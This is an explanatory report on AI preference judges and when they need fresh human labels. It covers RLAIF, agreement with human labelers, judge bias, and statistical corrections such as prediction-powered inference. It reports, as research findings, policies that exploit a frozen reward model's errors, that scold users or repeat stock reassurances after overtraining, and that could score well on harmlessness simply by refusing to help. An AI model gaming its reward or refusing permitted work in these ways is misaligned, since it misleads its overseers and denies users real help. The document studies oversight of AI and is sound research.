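# When AI Preference Judges Still Need Fresh Human Labels as the Models They Judge Surpass Them

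## How AI judges came to label preferences, and what re-anchoring means

A large language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it is more likely to continue a prompt than to answer it. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant. Some prompts have no single correct reply, such as a message from someone panicking about tomorrow's presentation, but most people can read two replies and pick the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these choices to train the model toward the kind of answers people prefer. Since 2022, developers have increasingly used another language model, the judge, to make the comparisons. This is cheap and fast, but as the trained model improves, so does the risk that the judge is grading work it cannot assess.

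### One round of preference training

The model being trained is called the policy. In each round, the policy writes two answers to a prompt, and a labeler picks one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to various models. When a person asked who was president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred the second answer. These answers came from two different models, whereas both answers in a training round usually come from one policy. In either case, the record consists of a prompt, a winning answer and a losing answer.

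In the classic recipe the developer then fits a reward model to many thousands of such records. This is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it gives each answer a single number instead of predicting the next word. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. If A leads by one point, it wins about 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by three points, about 95 percent. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. Adding ten points to every score would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between scores, so a score means little unless it is compared with another answer's score.

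Next, the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the labeled pairs.

Either way, the policy changes, and so do its answers. Suppose it now always names the South African president correctly, and its two answers differ in something else, perhaps whether they give a date or a source. The old label trained the reward model to score a wrong name lower, which is still correct but doesn't help it choose between these answers. This mismatch between the labeled answers and the ones the policy now produces is called distribution shift. Liu and colleagues state formally that accuracy on the training answers doesn't guarantee accuracy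 on the answers an optimized policy produces, and that optimization can concentrate on the regions where the reward model errs. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) attributes the problem to pairing a changing policy with a fixed reward model, whose approximation errors get worse as training continues.

The traditional remedy is to keep collecting preference data. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026), who has trained several open models, says this data is most useful when it is "on-policy", meaning the answers come from the current family of models. He cites the 14 stages of data collection behind Meta's Llama 2. He also acknowledges that the need for on-policy data "is not well documented". The case for it rests partly on developers' reports of what they did.

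### A model in the labeler's place

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, keeps this loop but has an AI model pick the winner. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced the term in *Constitutional AI*. They wanted to make an assistant at Anthropic less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. Their policy wrote two answers to a provocative prompt. A second language model, the judge, received the conversation, the answers as options A and B, and one of 16 written principles chosen at random. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The researchers used the probability the judge assigned to each letter as a graded label, so a narrow preference counted for less than a strong one. They fitted a reward model to these labels, and training went on as before.

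When the judge reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities moved close to 0 or 100 percent, and the policy trained on these labels learned to give more extreme responses. The researchers then limited the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which worked better.

People still did a lot of the work. They wrote the principles (in what Bai and colleagues call a fairly ad hoc way), the worked examples in the judge's prompt, and 42,496 of the provocative prompts. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness, while the judge supplied only the 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness. At the end, crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between 24 snapshots of the models.

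Developers have since given AI judges more of the work. A judge may now write out its reasons or score an answer against a rubric, a checklist made for that one prompt. It may supply labels for fitting a reward model, as in Constitutional AI, or score the policy's answers directly during training. The word "judge" covers both the labeling model and the reward model. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) arrange these methods on a ladder. At the bottom, a person judges each answer. Higher up, a reusable evaluator applies human criteria to any number of answers, and higher still, the reward needs no human evaluation. Even at that level, according to them, human intent enters through objectives, initial data, safety constraints and independent audits.

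### Three forms of re-anchoring

Re-anchoring means collecting new human judgments on the current policy's answers and using them to audit, refit or re-instruct the judge. This definition excludes some similar methods. Bai and colleagues noted that a developer could keep the reward model up to date by having the judge label the policy's latest answers, which would fully automate the process. The labels would be fresh, but they would carry over any mistaken preferences the judge already had. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* feeds the policy's internal states into the reward model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) has the reward model improve itself on the policy's own output while the policy trains. Both methods address distribution shift, but neither adds new information about what people think of the answers. Buying more human labels on an older model's answers would add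 human judgments, but not of the current policy's answers.

In an audit, people label a sample of the current policy's answers, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's without changing the judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls for held-out human judgments of the final system because a high reward-model score is not enough. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking the distribution of scores, disagreement among verifiers, and answers with unusually high reward but weak independent support. These statistics require no human labels, but they become part of an audit only when a person reads the answers they flag.

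An audit may also find nothing wrong. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tested a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. The test used all 25,600 answers that a small policy wrote during each training run, and took its gold labels, the ones treated as correct, from an answer key. The judge's average calibration error, the gap between its stated probabilities and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.074, against 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward it gave never rose above the policy's true accuracy. So a frozen judge, one not updated during training, can stay accurate while the policy changes. However, the questions had an answer key and the policy had 1.7 billion parameters, so the test was quite different from open-ended work by a frontier policy.

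Refitting changes the judge's parameters. The developer adds the new human labels to the training set and retrains the reward model, or fine-tunes the judge on them. This shifts scores everywhere, including on answers nobody checked. Refitting usually takes far more labels than an audit.

Rewriting the instructions changes only the text that the judge reads. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against their reward model made the policy scold users or tell them in stock phrases that they were valued and cared for. They rewrote some of the principles to steer the judge away from accusatory and over-reactive answers. This seemed to improve behavior, though they offer only a qualitative impression. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tests this kind of revision quantitatively. General rubrics written by people predicted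 human preferences between research reports at close to chance, while a model trained on human preferences to write a separate rubric for each query reached about 65 percent. That procedure refits one model to re-instruct another, so the forms of re-anchoring can overlap. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends that developers keep version records of rubrics and prompts as part of the reward function. This is sensible because changing a sentence in the judge's prompt changes the training target.

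Which form of re-anchoring a developer needs depends on whether the old judgment is in written instructions or in a model trained on old labels. In earlier work, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the more harmless answer, and they probably rewarded many evasive refusals. For the Constitutional AI evaluations, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Their older reward model, trained on the earlier human labels, likely went on rewarding evasion. That model took no written instructions, so correcting it required new labels.

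### Two crossing points

According to Bai and colleagues, AI supervision may work if the supervisor's capability can grow in proportion to that of the model it supervises, and if the supervisor stays aligned with human goals. A frozen judge's capability is fixed, so it fails the first condition once the policy improves enough. At some point the policy surpasses the judge on the task, and the policy–judge gap, the difference in capability between them, then favors the policy. People can still help at this stage. For example, a mathematician can spot a flawed proof that the judge accepted, and her label provides information that the judge lacked.

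The policy may also surpass the people who would do the checking. Yang and colleagues observe that when tasks approach or exceed expert difficulty, evaluators may themselves need a model's help to find errors. Fresh labels from unaided people are then fallible too, and refitting the judge to them could make it worse. This point usually comes later than a comparison of raw skill suggests, because people can often recognize a better answer that they could not have written. It also depends on who the people are and how long they have, so a policy can reach it years earlier with crowdworkers who have five minutes than with specialists who have a week.

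The two crossings need not come in that order. If a developer uses a very strong judge to train a smaller policy, the policy may surpass the available labelers while it is still weaker than the judge. When a labeler and the judge then disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong. On some questions, neither crossing applies. Two people may both understand an answer perfectly but weigh candor against kindness differently, and no gain in capability would settle which of them the judge should follow.

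A developer has to decide when an AI judge needs fresh human labels. One common view is that more labels add little once the judge agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. There are three objections to this view: the agreement rate can hide a consistent bias toward one kind of answer, a judge can do well on ordinary answers but fail on those beyond its competence, and when people disagree about values, there is no single right label to match. If these objections hold, the developer needs to know what to check the judge against when people can no longer tell unaided which answer is better, and what measurable sign should trigger a new round of labeling.

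### Human preference data in 2026

The leading laboratories mostly keep secret how much they still rely on human preferences, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a capable model costs less than a cent. Yet he judges that AI feedback has clearly not replaced human data, and he reports that companies often regard their human data as a major technical advantage. NVIDIA, one of the more open developers, combines human preferences bought from the vendor Scale AI with feedback from language models. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human labels noisy but low in bias, and AI labels consistent but more biased. He advises newcomers to start with AI feedback and expects larger operations to add human labels later. Even a small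 contract with a human-data vendor, delivered in weekly batches, costs around half a million dollars.

Press reports suggest that the type of paid work is changing. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), 虎嗅网's article on the Chinese and American data trade, reports that demand has moved from labeling to tasks, training environments and verifiers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes professionals who write model answers and long lists of criteria for judging answers. Mercor, which recruits such people, claims that about 30,000 of them work on its platform each week. Some workers still grade outputs directly. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes contractors who evaluate and grade outputs for companies such as OpenAI and Meta, and a worker in the 凤凰网 story moved from writing criteria to rating real users' conversations with a chatbot. It is hard to establish from outside whether ratings like hers are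 used to refit a judge, to audit one, or for something else. On her first project, nobody told her who the client was or what the data was for.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Researchers without a budget therefore rely on mixtures of datasets. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the contents of one such mixture, the RLHFlow collection. UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled, contributes 340,025 examples, more than the four sets of human origin combined: 115,396 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 93,301 from Reddit interactions, 37,131 from HelpSteer and 26,874 from a safety dataset with expert labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that the best open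 reward models did poorly on most existing benchmarks, and then introduced a much larger dataset of 40 million pairs that people and models curated together.

Researchers still use old labels because they lack newer ones. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (April 2026), a study of reward models, uses HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people compared answers from models dating from 2022 or earlier.

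## The argument that matching human agreement is enough

People who compare the same two answers often disagree, so no judge can agree with all of them. The obvious standard for a good judge is therefore the rate at which people agree with each other. On this view, once a judge agrees with people that often, more human labels add nothing.

### The argument step by step

The first premise is that human judgment defines the target. A developer can check a mathematics answer against a key, but the only standard for a summary or a piece of advice is what people prefer. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) start from the same premise in *ALTRA-TEST*, where they propose a statistical test for whether models can replace human labelers.

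People also make mistakes when they report their preferences. They get tired, misread an answer, or guess when two answers are close. Suppose one answer in each pair really is better by people's own standards, and each labeler picks it 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Even a perfect judge would agree with a randomly chosen labeler only 90 percent of the time. By the same arithmetic, a judge that agrees with labelers 82 percent of the time must be right 90 percent of the time, which makes it as accurate as another human labeler. This step assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the labelers', because shared mistakes would raise agreement without making the judge more accurate.

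The judge is also much cheaper than human labelers. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) estimates that labeling one pair of summaries cost about $0.06 with GPT-4 and $0.67 with a human labeling service, at 2023 prices. A frozen judge is also more consistent in one respect, because it applies the same instructions to every pair, while a pool of workers changes from month to month. But its verdict can still depend on the order in which it sees the summaries. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order, their largest judge chose the same position both times in 18 percent of cases, so they averaged its verdicts over both orders.

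These premises make a strong case. Fitting a reward model averages over many labels, so random mistakes largely cancel out. If the judge is as accurate as a person at a tenth of the price, the money for 10,000 human labels buys 100,000 from the judge. The judge can also label the policy's latest answers, so distribution shift alone is no reason to collect more human labels.

A judge's matching one person's accuracy is a reason to replace one labeler, but not a panel. The majority of three such labelers would be right about 97 percent of the time, because the other two usually outvote one labeler's mistake. Asking a frozen judge the same question three times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistake.

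### Agreement between GPT-4 and people on MT-Bench

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories such as writing, math and coding, and collected answers from six chatbots. Fifty-eight labelers, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared each pair, once in each order, and the researchers counted inconsistent verdicts as ties.

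On the first question of each conversation, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen labeler 85 percent of the time, and two labelers agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Chance would give 50 percent. With ties included, the rates were 66 and 63 percent, against 33 percent by chance. On the follow-up questions, GPT-4 agreed with a labeler more often than two labelers agreed with each other when ties were excluded (85 to 82 percent), but slightly less often when ties were included (66 to 67 percent). If mistakes are independent, as in the simple model above, the first-question rates without ties imply that each labeler was right about 89 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 94 percent.

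Zheng and colleagues also sampled 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and pick the better reply. GPT-4 agreed with the user in 87 percent of the cases where neither called a tie.

The headline figure of 85 percent excludes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and the labelers, because GPT-4 or the labeler called a tie. Part of GPT-4's lead also comes from how the researchers measured agreement, since a judge that always sided with the majority would have agreed with a random labeler 90 percent of the time.

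Agreement also depended heavily on which chatbots wrote the answers, which is a bigger problem for applying the result to training. It was about 70 percent for chatbots of similar quality and nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no instruction tuning, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. In preference training, both answers in a pair usually come from a single policy and are likely to be closer in quality. People would probably agree less with each other on such pairs too, and the judge might still match that rate, but the overall MT-Bench figures do not establish that.

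When a labeler disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. Labelers called the explanation reasonable in 75 percent of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. That may be right, but people can also abandon a correct vote because an explanation is fluent, and most of the questions had no answer key to check the votes against.

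### Training on human labels and on AI labels

Developers ultimately care about the trained policy. Lee and colleagues, at Google, compared human and AI labels directly. They had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, relabel existing datasets of answer pairs that already had human preference labels. They fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to the AI labels, and trained a policy against each. The policies and reward models were all built on PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model than the judge. Human raters then compared the trained policies with each other and with the supervised baseline, the model before preference training.

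| What the raters judged | Policy trained on AI labels | Policy trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Answers rated harmless (baseline: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, raters preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries 50 percent of the time and its helpful answers 52 percent, neither significantly different from an even split. The AI-trained policy did significantly better on harmlessness, but raters judged only whether each answer was harmful, so a policy could score well by refusing to help.

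Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and people tend to prefer longer summaries. The correction in the table estimates how often each policy would beat the baseline if their summaries were equally long. It removes more than half of the gain on summaries but leaves the two policies about equal.

These results support the argument's conclusion better than its reasoning. On summaries, the judge matched the human label 78 percent of the time, while earlier researchers estimated that people agreed with each other 73 to 77 percent of the time on the same dataset. But Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human labeler was highly confident, which are probably easier, so the two rates are not directly comparable. With its best prompts, the judge matched human labels only 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 72 percent on harmlessness. Reward models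 fitted to AI labels also predicted held-out human preferences less accurately than those fitted to human labels on all three tasks (74 percent against 79 on summaries, and 68 against 76 on helpfulness). Yet the policies trained with AI labels did as well or better, so matching human labels cannot be the whole reason that the AI labels worked.

Lee and colleagues also tried combining human and AI labels for summarization. A policy trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for one trained on human labels alone. The difference was not significant, and raters had no clear preference between the two policies. This result would be expected if the labels are interchangeable, but it doesn't test the argument's claim that adding new human labels to AI ones would not help, because the researchers added AI labels to human ones.

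The human labels in the main comparison came from existing datasets, and nobody collected new ones on the trained policies' answers. Lee and colleagues suggest, but leave to future work, an experiment that would come much closer to testing fresh labels. In it, researchers would train a policy on AI feedback first, then collect human preferences on its answers and continue training with those. Their study therefore gives good evidence that AI labels can replace a fixed stock of human labels on these tasks, but little evidence on whether re-anchoring would have improved the policy further.

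### Tests for replacing a labeler

An agreement rate has no built-in passing threshold, so *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the comparison between a model and human labelers into a pass-or-fail statistical test. The test needs at least three human labelers and 50 to 100 items. The researcher sets aside one labeler and checks, item by item, whether the model or that person comes closer to the remaining labelers. A significance test then shows whether the model does at least as well as the person, with a small allowance because the model is cheaper. The researcher repeats this for each labeler, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of them. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompt.

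The procedure compares the model with individual labelers, so, as Omar and colleagues point out, it needs the same people to label every item. Preference data rarely looks like that, because a large pool of workers may each label only a few pairs. AltRA-Test, their version, needs several labels for each item but does not need to know who gave them. With the default settings it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human labels for each.
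2. Measure how well these labels agree. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the judge's label, and measure agreement again.
4. Allow a small loss. The default margin is 10 percent of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha.
5. Repeat this with many new samples, 300 in the experiments. The judge passes if the loss stays within the margin in at least about 95 percent of them.

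The condition for one sample is:

(mixed alpha − human alpha) + 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) > 0

The margin allows a larger drop in agreement when people disagree more with each other. On MultiPref, a preference dataset, the human alpha was 0.28, so a mixed panel's alpha could fall to about 0.21 and still pass. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, it rose to 0.33. On Flickr8k-Expert, an image dataset where the human alpha was 0.87, the lowest acceptable value was about 0.86. The best mixed panel reached 0.85, so no judge passed.

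Omar and colleagues first checked the test in simulations where they knew the right labels. With 200 items, it accepted 98 percent of simulated judges that were more accurate than the simulated people, and fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it still accepted 88 percent of the better judges. They ran a similar check on one real dataset, CIFAR-10H, which has human labels for small images as well as gold labels from the original dataset. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. These results are good evidence that accuracy can be inferred from agreement, at least for questions with a definite answer.

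They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, which left 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With the default prompt, which has the judge reason before answering, 71 pairs (35 percent) passed. With the best prompt for each pair, 95 (47 percent) passed. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because trying up to five prompts and keeping the best gives a poor judge several chances to pass by luck.

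In 49 of the 71 default passes, the mixed panel agreed more than the all-human one. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets, while some small open models passed on only two of twelve. The dataset mattered more than the judge. Every judge passed on one dataset, and none passed on four others, including one about persuasion and one about hate speech. Omar and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a judge separately for each task. Their results contradict any general claim that current models can substitute for human labelers, but support it for many particular tasks.

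About 100 items were often enough. Among judges that passed with 300 items, the median number needed was 111. At the prices Lambert estimates, collecting three human labels on each of 100 items would cost from $300 to a few thousand dollars, which is cheap enough to repeat. The test is worth repeating because a pass applies only to the kind of items in the sample, and the policy's answers change as it trains. The formal version of the argument therefore still requires some fresh human labels.

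Preference data is also where a pass is hardest to interpret. In most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs, the human alpha was below 0.2. When people agree this little, the margin is so wide that a bad judge can pass. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only where alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref meets this condition, but their preference datasets for images, video and speech do not. A developer whose labelers barely agree has to improve their agreement, perhaps with clearer instructions, before asking whether a model could replace one of them.

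A judge can also pass the test against the whole pool of raters but fail it against a group within that pool. DICES-350 contains ratings of whether chatbot conversations are safe, along with each rater's age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when the researchers drew labels from all raters. When they ran the test separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. Testing by group requires at least three labels per item from every group, so it needs many more human labels than the pooled test.

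No version of the test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the human labelers. The test measures the judge against people, so it relies on the argument's first premise, that people's shared judgment is the right target.

### Results from judges stronger than the policy

In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, the judge was much larger than the policy, as was normal in early research on AI feedback. The method may have worked because the judge was a good substitute for human preferences, or because it passed some of its greater ability to the weaker policy.

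Sharma, Keh and colleagues found strong evidence for the second explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024). Open models at the time usually learned first by imitating demonstrations (example answers written by a stronger model, the teacher) and then from AI feedback. In popular datasets the teacher was GPT-3.5 and the judge was the more capable GPT-4, so AI feedback also gave the policy its first chance to learn from GPT-4.

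The researchers separated the two effects by changing the teacher. They trained several open models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on the same prompts. With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, adding feedback from GPT-4 often raised a model's win rate against a reference model by more than 10 percentage points. But when GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for all the prompts, imitation alone did as well or better, and adding GPT-4's feedback brought little or no further gain. They found the same pattern with Claude as both teacher and judge.

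This is striking because the evaluation favored AI feedback. The model that supplied the preferences also scored the final answers, with the same prompt template, so a policy trained on those preferences should have had an advantage. No human raters checked whether the answers had improved.

Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simulation with 100 possible answers. The teacher's answers were typically around the 80th percentile in quality, and the weaker policy's around the 40th. The judge's preferences were correct, but it could only compare answers the policy had written, and few of those were very good. Preference training improved the policy, but copying the teacher improved it more, because demonstrations can show the policy answers it would rarely have written.

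They warn against extending this result to human feedback. People often find it easier to compare two detailed answers than to write one, so their comparisons can contain information that their demonstrations lack. Much of the gain measured in the earlier studies came from having a stronger model to copy. A developer whose policy is already as capable as any available judge has no such model, but human comparisons may still add information.

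Some of Lee and colleagues' other experiments suggest that AI feedback can work without a stronger judge. They used PaLM 2 Extra-Small to label summaries for a policy of the same size. It was a poor judge by the agreement standard, matching human labels only 63 percent of the time. Raters still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 68 percent of the time. Correcting for length lowered that figure to 59 percent, the same as with the large judge.

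In another experiment, the judge was the same model as the starting policy, and it scored helpful answers directly during training. Raters preferred the trained policy's answers to the starting model's 66 percent of the time, so by the end the policy wrote better answers than its judge would have.

These experiments show that a judge can be useful without being stronger than the policy. But the two began about equal, and the policy became only modestly stronger, on short summaries and everyday conversations that the judge could understand. The experiments do not test a policy that starts much stronger than its judge, or one whose answers contain errors the judge cannot find. Success with a stronger judge does not test these cases either, because that judge could often have written the better answer itself. A developer facing either case would need evidence from the harder task, with the weaker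 judge.

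## What an agreement rate leaves unmeasured

If a judge agrees with the gold labels on 85 percent of a policy's answers, it is wrong about the other 15 percent. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge approved bad answers, rejected good ones, or did some of each. That matters to a developer who wants to know how good a policy is or whether it has improved. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows how far an agreement rate can mislead such a developer and how much a few gold labels can help.

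### Agreement and judge bias

Dorner and colleagues give each answer a score of 1 if it is good and 0 if it is bad. Depending on the task, a good answer is one that matches an answer key, beats another model's answer, or is safe. Three numbers then describe how a judge treats a policy:

- b is the policy's true score, the share of its answers that are good according to the gold labels.
- p is the judge's true-positive rate, the share of the good answers that it approves.
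- q is the judge's true-negative rate, the share of the bad answers that it rejects.

The agreement rate adds up the correct approvals and the correct rejections:

agreement = b × p + (1 − b) × q

Judge bias is the judge's average score for the policy minus the policy's true score. Wrong approvals raise it and wrong rejections lower it:

judge bias = (1 − b) × (1 − q) − b × (1 − p)

Wrong approvals and wrong rejections both reduce agreement, but they offset each other in the bias. Suppose 70 of a policy's 100 answers are good, and the judge agrees with the gold labels on 85 of the 100. If all 15 mistakes are wrong approvals, the judge approves 85 answers. If they are all wrong rejections, it approves 55. In general, an agreement rate of r allows a bias as large as 1 − r in either direction, if the policy has enough bad answers to approve wrongly or enough good ones to reject wrongly.

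The bias can also differ between policies. Suppose a judge agrees with the gold labels 85 percent of the time on each of two policies, but its errors are all wrong rejections on one and all wrong approvals on the other. A policy with a true score of 80 percent could get 65 from the judge, while one with a true score of 55 percent gets 70. If the agreement rate on both policies is r, it guarantees the right order only when the better policy leads by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 30 points here. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and guaranteeing the order of two policies that are two points apart would require an agreement rate above 99 percent on both.

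These are worst cases. A judge with about the same bias on every policy gives inaccurate scores but still ranks the policies correctly. So a developer needs to know whether real judges' mistakes favor some policies over others.

### How a better policy can get a lower score

Suppose a judge grades policies A and B on 100 yes/no questions. It answers each question itself and marks a policy correct when their answers match. The judge is right on 80 questions. Both policies are also right on those 80, and each is right on some of the other 20.

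| Questions | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and policy both right | 80 | 80 |
| Judge wrong, policy right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, so their answers match | 15 | 5 |
| True score | 85 | 95 |
| Judge's score | 95 | 85 |

The judge ranks the two policies in the wrong order, even though its agreement rate is 80 percent for both. Its bias is +10 points for A and −10 for B. A policy loses a point for each additional question it gets right, because its answer no longer matches the judge's wrong one. Dorner and colleagues prove that the whole ranking reverses whenever the questions have two possible answers and every policy correctly answers every question that the judge gets right.

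Real policies rarely meet that condition exactly. But according to earlier research that they cite, a more accurate classifier is mostly right on the same items as a less accurate one, and on some others. They checked the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Llama 3 70B, which answers 79 percent of the questions correctly, judged the top ten models on a public leaderboard. Its labels changed the ranking a great deal but did not fully reverse it. With four options, the judge and the policy can both be wrong and still give different answers, which weakens the effect. The judge also never read the policy's reasoning, which might have helped it notice some of its own mistakes.

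Mistakes that the judge shares with the policies distort the ranking. Dorner and colleagues also simulated a judge that answers only 60 percent of MMLU questions correctly and picks a wrong option at random on the rest. It preserved the ranking almost perfectly. It approves 60 percent of correct answers and about 13 percent of wrong ones, so a ten-point lead shrinks to a bit under five points, but the better policy still ranks higher. This judge is more useful for ranking policies than Llama 3 70B, despite its much lower agreement rate.

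*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which two judges ranked a pair of models in the wrong order. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, marked each answer correct or incorrect, and the gold labels came from the answer key of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were larger than the models they marked, so the wrong ranking was probably not caused by a model surpassing its judge.

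Fiedler explains the error using a statistic called Youden's J, which is p + q − 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that approves right and wrong answers equally often. For Qwen's answers, J was 0.38 with one judge and 0.53 with the other. For Gemma's, it was 0.09 and 0.18, so the judges could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Correcting the judge with a few gold labels

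A developer can measure the bias and subtract it. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores a large random sample of the policy's answers. Experts, or whoever supplies the gold labels, score a much smaller one, and the judge scores that sample too. The estimate of the policy's true score is:

judge's average on the large sample + average of (gold score − judge's score) on the small sample

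Suppose the judge approves 80 percent of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge approves 83 and experts approve 74, so the judge seems to be nine points too generous. Subtracting those nine points from 80 gives a corrected estimate of 71 percent. Averaged over many such samples, this estimate equals the true score. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the method corrects the average bias without a model of the judge's errors.

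But 100 labels give only a rough estimate of the bias, and the correction can add more noise than the judge's 10,000 scores remove. A refined version, PPI++, therefore takes a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the plain average of the gold scores, with less weight on the corrected estimate when the judge's scores correlate less strongly with the gold scores. With the best weight, the result is never less precise than the gold labels alone.

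The gold labels have to come from the policy that the developer is measuring. It would be cheaper to measure p and q once and reuse them for every policy, and an older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, makes this possible:

estimated true score = (judge's average + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

Fiedler tried this on the biology questions, with p and q shared between the two models. The estimates were worse than the raw scores, putting Gemma 33 and 22 points behind, because dividing by a small J turns a small error in p or q into a large error in the result. PPI++, with separate gold labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 and 13.7 points, about three times its true lead. On math questions, where the judges were better and the two models practically tied, PPI++ came within about a point of the true difference, while the raw scores were off by four to five.

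Earlier and later versions of a policy in training are also different models, so the judge may make different mistakes on their answers. If it does, gold labels from the old version would give the wrong correction for the new one. A developer can check whether the old p and q still hold only by collecting some gold labels on the new version's answers. This is a reason to re-anchor even when the judge has not changed.

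### The factor-of-two limit

Gold labels are expensive, so a developer wants to know how many of them the judge can save. Dorner and colleagues show that this depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores. If a is the judge's average score for the policy, then:

ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (a(1 − a))

With unlimited free labels from the judge, each gold label is worth at most this many gold labels used alone:

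factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They prove that no other unbiased method can beat this if it treats the judge as a black box and samples at random. Their main theorem covers a policy that is at least as good at its task as the judge is at judging, meaning that the agreement rate is no higher than the policy's true score. If the agreement rate is also at least 50 percent, ρ² cannot exceed one half and the factor cannot exceed two, however many labels the judge provides.

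Suppose a policy gives 900 good answers and 100 bad ones, and three judges each agree with the gold labels on 900 of the 1,000.

| Judge | p | q | Judge bias | ρ² | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves 800 good answers, rejects all 100 bad ones | 0.89 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.44 | 1.8 |
| Approves 850 good answers, rejects 50 bad ones | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Approves everything | 1 | 0 | +0.10 | 0 | 1 |

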